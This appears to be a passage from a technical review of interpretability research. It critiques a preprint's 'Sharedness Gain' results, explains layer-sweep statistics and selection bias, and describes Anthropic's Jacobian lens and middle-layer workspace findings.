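Ma and colleagues generated prefixes from three families of artificial tasks. Prefixes in the first family describe relations between objects in a directed graph, those in the second describe registers, and those in the third give premises and rules for a proof. They used 10,600 prefixes for training, 2,280 for validation and 3,020 for testing, and kept all the continuations of a prefix in the same set. Each family has 16 operations for training the codes and four that appear only at test time. The operations include querying, comparing, inverting, verifying and updating.

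Two controls guard against shortcuts. In the first, pairs of prefixes have the same current answer but different signatures, like the two memories. In the second, groups of prefixes describe one situation in different words, so their signatures should match. Replacing names with random symbols also cut the accuracy of probes for surface wording from roughly 76–88% to 25–34%, so memorised names are unlikely to explain success on the re-encoded prompts.

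These are the results on the held-out operations, at a layer and token position chosen on validation data:

| Code | Length, Qwen2.5-1.5B (nats) | Mean distortion, Qwen | Length, Llama-3-8B (nats) | Mean distortion, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 1.187 | 0.328 |
| Local | 1.508 | 0.343 | 1.481 | 0.331 |
| Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 1.594 | 0.336 |
| Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 1.863 | 0.339 |

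Local is the closest alternative in both models. The Sharedness Gain is 1.508 − 1.292 = 0.216 nats for Qwen (95% interval 0.161 to 0.278) and 1.481 − 1.187 = 0.294 nats for Llama (0.208 to 0.391). The codes rank in the same order under other summaries of the model's answers. Qwen's gain is 0.184 when the signature covers only the permitted answer tokens and 0.238 when it covers whole answer sequences.

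The intervals are less informative than they look because they come from resampling only three task families. One resample in 27, or 3.7%, will consist of the family with the lowest gain three times. That is more than the 2.5% a standard 95% interval leaves out at each end, so if the resampling varies only the families, the interval runs from the lowest family's gain to the highest. It would then show that the gain is positive in all three families, but very little about a fourth family.

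A more direct test is to train the codes on two families and evaluate them on the third without refitting. The gain over Local shrank slightly, to 0.184 nats in Qwen and 0.271 in Llama. The distortion figures changed more:

| Family left out of training | Distortion, Shared | Distortion, Local |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 0.372 | 0.413 |
| Registers | 0.389 | 0.427 |
| Proofs | 0.401 | 0.448 |

The two codes had almost the same distortion on familiar families, but here Shared's distortion is about 0.04 lower every time. This may be the best evidence for Shared in the coding experiments, because it does not depend on how one penalizes complexity. The advantage could still partly reflect training, since the single Shared encoder learns from every example while each Local encoder learns only from its own operations. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Local may simply have overfitted its training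 families, though they think this less likely.

### Economy at an uncertain level of fidelity

On familiar families, the best and worst codes for any one model differ by at most 0.011 in mean distortion. Ma and colleagues therefore present their main result as a gain in efficiency, since the Shared code preserves about as much information as the others with fewer resources. They are right not to claim more, but codes with similar distortion could all preserve the information poorly.

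It is hard to tell whether a distortion of 0.34 is low, partly because the preprint doesn't specify the unit. In nats, 0.34 is almost exactly the distortion between the two memories in the example, which disagree completely on half of the requests. In bits, where the maximum is 1, it corresponds to complete disagreement on about a third of them. The preprint also reports a task accuracy of about 97% for the Shared code at the end of training. The two figures are consistent only if the reconstructed states usually keep the model's first choice of answer while greatly changing its confidence, or if the distortion and the accuracy refer to different outputs. The tables of results don't include the distortion of a code that discards the hidden state altogether, which would help show whether all four codes are good or all four are poor.

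The near-equal distortion also narrows down the source of the gain. The expected cost of encoding one answer distribution σ with an approximation σ̂ is

H(σ) + Σ σ log(σ / σ̂).

The first term is the model's own uncertainty about the answer, which is the same for every code and cancels out of the gain. The second depends on how good the approximation is. If the finished codes approximate the answers about equally well, most of the gain probably comes from the early blocks, when Local was still learning, or from explicit penalties for complexity. A reusable representation should make learning faster, but the penalties are chosen by the experimenters.

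### The charges for complexity

The block-by-block method already penalizes complexity, because a complex code needs more examples. Voita and Titov contrast it with a method that transmits the probe's weights explicitly, and treat the two as alternative estimates of the same quantity. In the ELMo experiment, the two estimates agreed fairly well, at 96 and 85 kilobits for parts of speech at the first layer. Ma and colleagues apply both penalties at once, and also add 0.02 nats for each number in the code and 0.05 nats for each gate.

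For a code of 64 numbers, the first penalty is 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 nats. This is more than the entire reported length of Llama's Shared code, which is 1.187 nats, and of Qwen's, which is only 0.847 nats when the signature covers just the answer tokens. The reported totals therefore cannot include the full penalty. Presumably the lengths are averages and the penalty has been scaled down, but the formula for L(A) is a sum over all the blocks, and the preprint does not give the divisor. If all four codes really are the same size, the penalty cancels out of the comparison whatever its scale.

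The gate penalty does not cancel. Distributed has 16 gates, which would add 0.80 nats to its code length if the penalty were not scaled. That is more than the 0.689 nats by which it trails Shared in Qwen or the 0.676 nats in Llama, so removing the penalty would make Distributed the shortest code in both models and turn the Sharedness Gain negative. This may overstate the problem, since the gate penalty was probably scaled down too, but the published figures are not enough to work out by how much. Ma and colleagues report that Shared stays ahead over a broad range of code sizes and complexity settings, though a table showing where the order changes would be more useful.

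Local has no gates, so the comparison behind the reported gain avoids this problem, but Local's listed parameter count does not match its stated design. The preprint lists 98,000 parameters for both Shared and Local in Qwen and describes this as an equal budget. One linear encoder from 1,536 numbers to 64 needs 1,536 × 64 = 98,304 weights, so Local's six encoders would need about 590,000. Local's encoders may be much narrower than stated, with outputs of about 11 numbers each, which would have put Local at a disadvantage. Otherwise, the table leaves out most of their weights, and the budgets were not equal.

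### Models with a known structure

Even if the Shared code wins a fair comparison, that would not show that the model's own operations read a single representation. The model in the earlier example stores B twice, once for copying and once for comparing. A Shared encoder could read either copy and reconstruct what both operations need, so the sharing would be in the encoder rather than the model. Ma and colleagues recognise a similar problem with their Distributed class, since an outside encoder can compress scattered components into one code even if the network reads them separately. They use transplant and path-blocking experiments to test whether the model itself uses the code.

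They also ran the whole method on small transformers they had built with a known structure. Each has six layers, hidden states of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 512 tokens. In some, all information has to pass through one bottleneck before reaching the operations that use it. Others have a separate workspace for each route, a gated combination of shared and separate routes, or no privileged route at all. The method had to identify each model's type from its activations and future signatures alone.

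| True structure | Classified as Shared | Local | Mixture | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Distributed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

It got 14 of the 16 right, which is clearly better than guessing and shows that it does not always favour Shared. But it wrongly labelled one of the 12 non-shared models Shared, an error rate of 8.3% when the target was below 5%. Ma and colleagues mark this criterion as only partly met. Twelve models are too few to test such a target, because a method with a true error rate of 20% would still make no mistakes on twelve models about 7% of the time.

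The two errors are more worrying than the overall rate because both involved Local models. The method therefore recognised only half of that class, and Local is the closest rival to Shared in Qwen and Llama. In the small models, the correct class beat the runner-up by 0.183 nats on average, which is about the size of Qwen's gain. The method could quite easily misclassify a real model that has separate but similar representations for its operations. The small models are also probably easier to classify than real ones, since each was built around one clean arrangement and a pretrained model may combine several.

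### How far to trust the preprint

Several numbers in the preprint are inconsistent. The abstract refers to five backbones (the underlying language models), but the text names six: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-3.8B. For the last four, it reports only the direction of the gain. The main table lists the worst family's distortion for Qwen's Shared code as 0.358, with a confidence interval elsewhere of 0.341 to 0.372. A figure in the supplement shows about 0.395 for the proof family, well outside that interval. The supplement also gives the relations family about 420 operations, although the protocol allows for 20. None of these discrepancies would reverse the main result, but together they make it hard to know which numbers came from which run.

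The supplement contains unfinished notes about its own release. One is an instruction to replace the shortened checksums for the two models "with complete hashes in the final reproducibility package". Other passages list what the released files should contain, including the separate costs of parameters and predictions for each block, which are needed to settle where the gain comes from. The supplement also includes a guide for reviewers on how "a favorable review" should and should not describe the findings.

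As of October 2026, there is no sign of a later version, public code, an independent review or a replication. The proposal to compare states by their answers to later operations does not depend on the reported numbers, and other researchers could test it with a simpler code and fewer penalties. The reported gains of 0.216 and 0.294 nats are much less reliable. The direction of the effect is plausible, especially given the results on held-out families, but its size could change substantially once someone recomputes it from the block-by-block records.

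## From scores to a layer curve, a cross-seed band and a chosen layer

Ma and colleagues measured their main gains at one layer, which they picked after comparing it with the others. This comparison is called a layer sweep. The procedure is much the same for any score, such as probe accuracy, description length or Sharedness Gain.

### The sweep, step by step

1. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping related examples together. Fix the token position, the score, the list of seeds and a rule for breaking ties.
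2. Run the model over every example and save the hidden state at that position in every layer.
3. For each layer ℓ and each seed r, fit a reader (a probe or an encoder) to the training set.
4. Score each reader on the validation set, giving s(ℓ, r), and average over the R seeds: m(ℓ) = (1/R) Σᵣ s(ℓ, r). Plotting m(ℓ) against depth gives the layer curve.
5. Compute the standard deviation of s(ℓ, r) over the seeds at each layer and draw it as a band around the curve.
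6. Select the layer with the highest m(ℓ) and write the choice down.
7. Score the readers for that layer, and no other, on the test set.

One pass through the model produces the states at every layer, so most of the work is fitting the readers. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) matched brain recordings to a model's embeddings and to each of its 32 layers. With two decoder designs and five seeds, this took 33 × 2 × 5 = 330 fits.

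Small decisions within these steps can leak test information or change which layer is chosen. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which predicts later story events from hidden states, rescaled each number in a state by its mean and standard deviation in the training set, and reused those values on the validation and test data. It set the penalty on large weights separately for each probe. It compared layers only on questions for which every layer had a valid probe, so no layer could score higher just because its questions were easier, and it broke exact ties in favor of the earlier layer.

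A separate validation set isn't always necessary. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers chose among 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation within the training data. They fitted each probe on four-fifths of the data, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been used for scoring once. They then tested the chosen layer on datasets they hadn't used to choose it.

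### Means and bands from five seeds

Suppose a sweep over four layers of a 28-layer model, with five seeds, gives these validation accuracies in per cent:

| | Layer 8 | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 70 | 80 | 82 | 76 |
| Seed 2 | 72 | 84 | 83 | 77 |
| Seed 3 | 69 | 79 | 81 | 74 |
| Seed 4 | 73 | 83 | 86 | 79 |
| Seed 5 | 71 | 84 | 83 | 74 |
| Mean | 71 | 82 | 83 | 76 |
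| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 2.35 | 1.87 | 2.12 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 69.0–73.0 | 79.1–84.9 | 80.7–85.3 | 73.4–78.6 |

At layer 20, the scores differ from their mean by −1, 0, −2, 3 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 14. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of seeds, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.87. The standard error is 1.87 / √5 = 0.84. For five seeds, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 2.776, so the 95% interval extends 2.776 × 0.84 = 2.3 points on each side of the mean.

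A band of one standard deviation at layer 20 would run from 81.1 to 84.9, slightly narrower than the 95% confidence interval. This is always the case with five independent seeds, because the interval extends 2.776 / √5 = 1.24 standard deviations each way. Read as an interval for the mean, the band would have a confidence level of about 91%. With seven or more seeds the band is wider than the interval, since the standard error keeps shrinking as seeds are added while the standard deviation does not. A band is therefore hard to interpret without a label and the number of seeds. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) follows good practice by stating that its error bars are standard deviations, not confidence intervals.

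Subtracting layer 14's score from layer 20's within each seed is a better way to compare the two layers than comparing their separate intervals. Both layers use the same seeds, so a seed that makes the task harder will usually lower both scores, and the subtraction removes this shared effect. The differences are 2, −1, 2, 3 and −1, with a mean of 1 and a 95% interval from −1.3 to 3.3. Layer 14 scores higher on two of the five seeds, and these data are not enough to tell which layer is better. The same calculation for layers 20 and 26 gives an interval from 5.5 to 8.5, so layer 26 is clearly worse than layer 20.

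In Voita and Titov's ELMo experiment, the layer with the higher part-of-speech probe score changed with the seed. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The description lengths of the two layers, however, barely changed with the seed and were well separated.

### What the seeds vary

A band covers only the sources of variation that differ between runs. In the brain-recording study, each seed produced a different split of the text into training and validation parts, and the decoder's starting weights and the order of its training batches also changed from fit to fit, so the band includes all three. However, each run trains on about 80% of the text, so any two runs share at least three-quarters of their training data, and the usual formula tends to underestimate the standard error.

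*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) tested probes for grammatical structure on text with randomly substituted words. A pilot ran every combination of three starting points for the probe and five random versions of the text. The largest standard deviation was 0.35 points, so the researchers concluded that one run was enough for the main experiments.

But a score can be very uncertain even when its band is narrow. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a syntax probe on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.625 with each of three seeds, so the standard deviation was zero. Every score in that comparison is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 examples. With 48 examples, a score of 0.625 has a sampling error of √(0.625 × 0.375 / 48), or about 0.07, and refitting the probe does not reduce it. The study's other standard deviations match a formula that divides by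 the number of seeds, n, instead of n − 1, which makes a three-seed band about 18% narrower.

The reader's own stability can change with depth too. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained 21 sparse autoencoders on each GPT-2 layer it tested. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. The share of features that recurred across seeds grew with depth. With such a reader, a band could narrow towards the later layers simply because the reader becomes more repeatable.

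### The "Hidden APIs" curve

Ma and colleagues combined each of five starting points for the encoder and reconstructor with each of five seeds for generating prompts, for 25 runs per model. The language models' weights stayed fixed, so the variation between runs shows how much the result depends on those starting points and the prompts.

Their layer curve plots the mean Sharedness Gain at each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a band of one standard deviation. The gain starts to rise at about layers 10 to 12, stays high from about layer 16 to layer 23 and peaks near layer 19. The model has 28 layers, so the high region covers 57% to 82% of the depth, which is middle-to-late rather than central. A companion plot also covers different token positions. They selected layer 19 at what they call the mid-state position.

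They describe the band as comparatively narrow, but the uncertainty in the mean depends on how many of the runs are independent. If all 25 were independent, the 95% interval for the mean would extend only about 0.4 standard deviations each way. If runs with the same prompt seed gave nearly the same result, there would in effect be five runs, and the interval would be wider than the band.

Ma and colleagues do not give the curve for each seed, though they note that it would be useful, because a stable average could hide seeds that peak at quite different layers. An extreme split between seeds is unlikely. If half of the runs had a gain of 0.4 at layer 19 and the other half had none, the mean would be 0.2 and the standard deviation would also be about 0.2. The preprint gives only one figure for variation across seeds, 0.204 ± 0.036, and that spread is far smaller. It is unclear which runs this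 figure covers, since 0.204 is below the gain reported for either model. If it does describe the selected layer, most seeds must have a substantial gain there, though each could still peak anywhere on the plateau.

The curve is also ambiguous in a way that a probe curve would not be, because it plots the difference in length between two codes. The gain could fall after layer 23 because the Shared code became longer or because the best alternative became shorter.

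### Models pretrained from different seeds

Another training run of Qwen might have put the peak at a different layer. To find out, researchers would need several copies of a model, each trained from scratch with a different random seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten such copies for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, in *PolyPythias*. The seed changes both the initial weights and the way documents are grouped into training batches.

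They probed these models for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, coreference and topic, and found scores and learning trajectories that were largely consistent across seeds. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers in accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. Each probe used a learned weighted mixture of all the layers, so if the most useful layer differed between seeds, the learned weights could differ too and the probe could score just as well. The scores therefore support the claim that the information is reliably available somewhere in the model, but they don't show that its depth is stable.

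*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) gives more direct evidence about position. In nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, Trott looked for attention heads that attend mainly to the preceding token. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in every case, but their position was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. That model has only six layers, so a one-layer difference is 17% of its depth, equivalent to almost five layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Trott measured attention patterns rather than probe scores, but the best layer for a probe that relies on what such heads copy could easily shift with them.

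Differences between runs may also grow with depth. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compared the hidden states of several copies of BERT and found that the distance between copies was around 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and more than 0.06 in the later layers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia-70M run and applied it to others. From layer 2 onward, its reconstructions of the other runs' states were worse on average than using the mean state every time. Rotating these states to line up with those of the first run restored most of the reconstruction quality, though less at the final layer.

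If the states of two runs differed only by a rotation, a probe trained on one would fail on the other, but a new probe could do equally well at the same layer. The layer curve could then be stable even though no probe could be reused. Plotting a layer-by-layer probe curve for each pretraining seed would test this directly, but none of these studies does so. The experiment is feasible because the Pythia checkpoints are public, but the result might not hold for larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of larger models from different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

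### How choosing the maximum inflates a score

Even if several layers were equally good, one would score highest by luck, and its score would on average be too high. Ma and colleagues' high region has eight layers. Suppose all eight had the same true gain and independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.036 nats. The largest of eight independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.42 on average, so with one seed the top score would exceed the true gain by an average of 1.42 × 0.036 ≈ 0.05 nats. Averaging over five seeds divides the noise by √5, which lowers the expected excess to 0.023 nats, still about a tenth of Qwen's reported gain of 0.216. With 28 equally good layers, the expected excess would be about 0.07 nats for one seed and 0.03 for five.

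The true excess is probably smaller, since the scores of neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of ρ, the excess would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it. The excess also shrinks when one layer is clearly the best. Adding seeds does not reduce noise that all the seeds share, such as noise from a small validation set that happens to favour one layer.

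Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much accuracy rises when a layer is chosen and scored on the same examples. They tested 16 models on 11 tasks, such as naming the last letter of a word. They split the examples into three folds, with each word in only one fold, and compared 12 layers. For each fold, they chose the best layer using the other two folds and scored it on the one left out. Reporting the highest point of the layer curve instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

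The effect can be much larger. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks trained on electrical recordings of the brain, in 36 combinations of model, benchmark and starting weights. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, the intermediate layer chosen on test data beat the output, but the one chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output. In one of these, an apparent advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

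Luck in the test scores accounts for only part of such a drop. Researchers using validation data can also choose a layer that really is worse on the test set, particularly if the two sets differ, as recordings of different people might. In 11 combinations, the intermediate layer kept a real advantage of up to 0.202. Where the advantage was largest, a copy of the model with random weights had a similar curve, so the advantage came from the network's design rather than its training.

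### Choosing and reporting a layer

Choosing the layer on validation data keeps the choice from inflating the test score, as long as nobody then tries other layers on the test set. Ma and colleagues state that they fixed layer 19 this way and did not rescan. If so, the choice of layer has not inflated the test gain of 0.216, although the peak of the validation curve may still be too high.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) chose layers in two stages to save computation. It picked a handful of candidates from a one-seed sweep, then chose between them using seven new seeds. On separate test data, the chosen layers scored lower than on validation in nine of 12 models. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.275 to 0.236. Selecting layers by their validation scores would produce this pattern, though nine or more drops out of 12 would also occur by chance about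 7% of the time.

In the introspection study, the researchers rotated over seeds instead, selecting settings on two and scoring them on the third. This removes luck that differs between seeds, but if all three seeds used the same questions, luck in those questions would still carry over. The researchers also say they chose the fixed settings for their main analysis after looking at the sweep, which could introduce some of the same bias.

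When data are scarce, nested cross-validation avoids reserving a fixed part of them for validation. The researcher sets aside one fold, runs a cross-validated sweep over all layers on the rest, refits the best layer's reader and scores it on the fold set aside. Repeating this for every fold and averaging the scores gives an estimate for the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. With five folds at both levels and 28 layers, this takes 5 × (28 × 5 + 1) = 705 fits per seed, compared with 28 for a single split. It also produces five choices of layer, and if these are far apart, the best layer is not well determined.

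Ordinary cross-validation does not prevent selection bias when using the same folds to choose a layer and report its score. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) chose the layer with the highest average score on held-out folds, so no probe was judged on its own training examples. But that layer's score on those folds is the maximum of many noisy scores, so reporting it would tend to overstate how well the layer performs.

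A bootstrap can also measure the uncertainty in the best layer's position. It repeatedly draws five seeds with replacement from the original five, recomputes the curve and records the best layer. For the invented scores above, the best layer is 20 in 91% of resamples and 14 in the other 9%. These percentages probably understate the uncertainty, because five seeds represent the possible variation poorly and the bootstrap leaves the validation examples fixed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which introduced 25 copies of BERT pretrained from different seeds, proposes a "Multi-Bootstrap" that resamples the seeds and the test examples together. Using the same method on validation data would give a fairer range for the best layer.

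Reporting every layer whose score is statistically indistinguishable from the best is often more informative than reporting only one. In the invented example these are layers 14 and 20, because the interval for their difference includes zero. With many layers, the intervals should be wider to allow for the number of comparisons. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a simpler rule. A layer is informative if its margin above chance is at least 95% of the best layer's margin, and the rule selects the earliest informative layer. If chance is 50%, the best margin in the example is 33 points and the cut-off is an accuracy of 81.35%, so the rule selects layer 14 even though layer 20 has the highest mean.

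When many layers are close to a perfect score, naming one of them as the best means very little, because the maximum of a saturated curve depends on how one breaks ties. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports full sweeps for this reason. The plateau from layer 16 to layer 23 describes Ma and colleagues' result better than layer 19 alone does.

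## The middle band found with the Jacobian lens

In the same month as Ma and colleagues' preprint, Anthropic also published evidence for a broad band of middle layers. The paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's language model, Claude, using a new readout called the Jacobian lens. The lens is computed from the model's derivatives, so unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples.

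### How the lens reads and edits a state

If one adds a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, the final hidden states at that position and all later ones shift slightly. At position t′ the shift is approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ.

The table of derivatives in brackets is the Jacobian, and it depends on the text. Pushing a state towards "France" might favour "Paris" in one passage and "wine" in another. To find what a change tends to do in general, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

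J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over t, t′ ≥ t and passages.

Averaging cancels effects that change sign between texts. Suppose a push in direction *a* raises the score of "France" by 2 in each of two passages, while a push in direction *b* raises it by 3 in one and lowers it by 3 in the other. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens responds to *a* and misses *b*, although *b* had the larger effect in both passages.

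To read a state h, one multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's own final steps, normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The lens assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-ranked tokens describe the state. Each token has a lens vector, a row of W_U J_ℓ, and its score is roughly the inner product of that vector with h. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the exact formula, which also includes the learned weights of the normalisation step.

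Lens vectors can also edit a state. To exchange two concepts, one places their lens vectors side by side in a table V, finds how much of each the state contains, c = V⁺h (where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse), and swaps the two amounts:

h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c).

In an example where states have only three numbers, the "France" vector is (1, 0, 0), the "China" vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state is (3.6, 0.8, 5). This state is 3 parts "France", 1 part "China" and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). The swap changes it to 1 part "France" and 3 parts "China" and leaves the remainder alone, giving (2.8, 2.4, 5). A double-strength swap makes the same change twice, giving −1 part "France" and 5 parts "China".

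### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older methods also turn a middle layer's state into a ranking of tokens. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly, which is the same as replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. It assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, an assumption that becomes less accurate further from the output. The tuned lens trains a linear map and a bias term at each layer to match the model's final prediction.

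On a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" through the unspoken concept Mars, the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red" but gives meaningless fragments in the lower half of the network. The tuned lens gives "red" from about 38% of the depth onwards, so its top reading skips the intermediate step.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts whose unspoken intermediate steps were known. The Jacobian lens recovered the steps best on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, which matters little if the aim is to find intermediate steps. In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely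 from its bias term, which is the same for every input.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so a sum of enough lens vectors could produce practically any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many vectors the sum can include. The J-space at a layer is the set of all sums of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. A state's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to the state, and the rest of the state lies outside the J-space.

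Every layer has a J-space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, uses "J-space" to mean the range of layers where the lens works best, but that range is a separate finding.

### Where the band begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues report most results for 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5, renumbered on a scale from 0 to 100. Neighbouring measurements are about four units apart, so boundaries can't be located more precisely than to within about four units.

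They first calculated how similar the lens vectors within each layer are to one another, and then compared these patterns between layers. The layers formed three blocks, covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch and a short stretch at the end. They call these the sensory, workspace and motor regions. Four other measures change at about the same depths:

| Measure | Before about 38 | About 38 to 92 | After about 92 |
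|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top lens token matches the model's predicted next token | near zero | rises slowly | rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis, or how sharply the readout favours a few tokens | near zero | high | falls |
| How long the top token persists across nearby positions, relative to shuffled positions | near zero | high | falls towards zero |
| Share of dimensions needed to describe the lens vectors | small | large | somewhat larger |

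All of these measures depend on the lens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the averaged Jacobian broke down in the early layers and squeezed all the lens vectors into a few directions, the readouts would contain little information, and several of the measures could be low for that reason alone. The lens could also affect the late boundary, because J_ℓ approaches the identity matrix near the last layer, so the readout has to approach the model's prediction. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early boundary might be an artefact and describe their choice of the late boundary as somewhat post hoc.

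Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens preferentially identifies directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across positions and have consistent effects in different contexts. The directions it finds therefore persist across positions partly because the lens selects for persistence. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether such directions amount to a workspace.

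*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) separates two effects of a state that the lens mixes together, its effect on the output at or near its own position and its effect through a few concepts that matter later. It proposes keeping only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians and treating the rest as noise. The band's late boundary is supposed to mark where upcoming words take over from longer-lasting concepts, so changing this mixture could well move the boundary.

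### A test with mixed words

The best evidence for the early boundary is an experiment whose main measurement does not use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A.

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and increased α from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A). At each layer they measured how far the state at that position had moved from its pure-B value towards its pure-A value:

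share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖².

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A by construction. If a layer passes the mixture along unchanged, an α of 0.3 should give a share of about 0.3, and in the early layers the share did roughly follow α. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at some threshold α, which means the model treated the word as one country or the other.

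Gurnee and colleagues compare this to "ignition" in global workspace theory, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of one interpretation into the workspace. They also found that the range of α over which the share rises from 10% to 90% narrowed steeply between about layers 21 and 42. Layer 38 is therefore close to the end of a transition that spans a fifth of the network.

The part of the state outside the J-space made the same transition slightly later. At the most ambiguous mixtures, the J-space component had usually settled on one country by about halfway through the model, while the rest of the state was often still in between. By the middle of the band, both parts had mostly settled.

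The whole state changes at roughly the same depth as the boundary, so the boundary is unlikely to be purely an artefact of the lens. This change doesn't show that the information is now available to many operations, because a model could resolve a word to one meaning and still pass it to only one circuit. The experiment also shows that the lens can read some things before layer 38. When the input was a single country, that country began to appear in the readout after only a few layers.

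### One swap under sixteen functions

Gurnee and colleagues tested for sharing by checking whether one edit would change the answers to several different questions. They took prompts about France, such as ones asking for its capital, main language and continent, and made the same edit to each, swapping the lens vectors for France and China across a band of middle layers. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

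The full experiment had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four functions and four items. Four items make 12 ordered pairs to swap, so there were 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials. The answer that matched the new item became the model's top prediction in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

More than half of the successes at normal strength came from countries, where 42 of 48 swaps worked. No swap of number words worked. The other 34 successes came from 96 trials with months and animals, and few of these successes involved animals. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, although the new answer often moved up the ranking.

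Swaps tended to fail when the original item was only weakly present in the lens readout. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the results with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number may not line up with the lens vector for the number's name. Either way, a shared representation that works well for countries doesn't extend to everything the model can reason about.

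Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues from the France example that the questions must all draw on one shared representation, since with separate copies a single edit could have changed only one answer. This doesn't follow, because a lens vector can cover several copies at once. Suppose the state has four numbers, with France as (1, 1, 0, 0) and China as (0, 0, 1, 1). The circuit for capitals reads only the first and third numbers, and the circuit for languages reads only the second and fourth. Exchanging France and China changes both answers, although the two circuits have no number in common. The two stored copies of register B in the discussion of Sharedness Gain raise the same difficulty. The swaps do show that one simple edit can control several operations, which may be all an outside tool needs from an interface.

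The model's weights also give some evidence of sharing. Gurnee and colleagues passed lens vectors and random directions through the next layer's feed-forward network and compared the sizes of the outputs. The ratio of lens to random was about 1 before the band, rose to roughly 10 within it and fell again in the last layers. The lens favours directions that grow from layer to layer, so some of this amplification is expected.

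They also identified the 1% of attention heads in the band that best copy lens vectors from one position to another. Switching off these heads reduced the share of trials in which the model reported a concept planted in its hidden states from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. The effect was fairly specific, since switching off the copying heads changed next-token predictions at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

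### Tasks that ignore the swap

Some tasks make no use of the J-space, even when the relevant concept is readable there. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and exchanged the lens vector for that language with another. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
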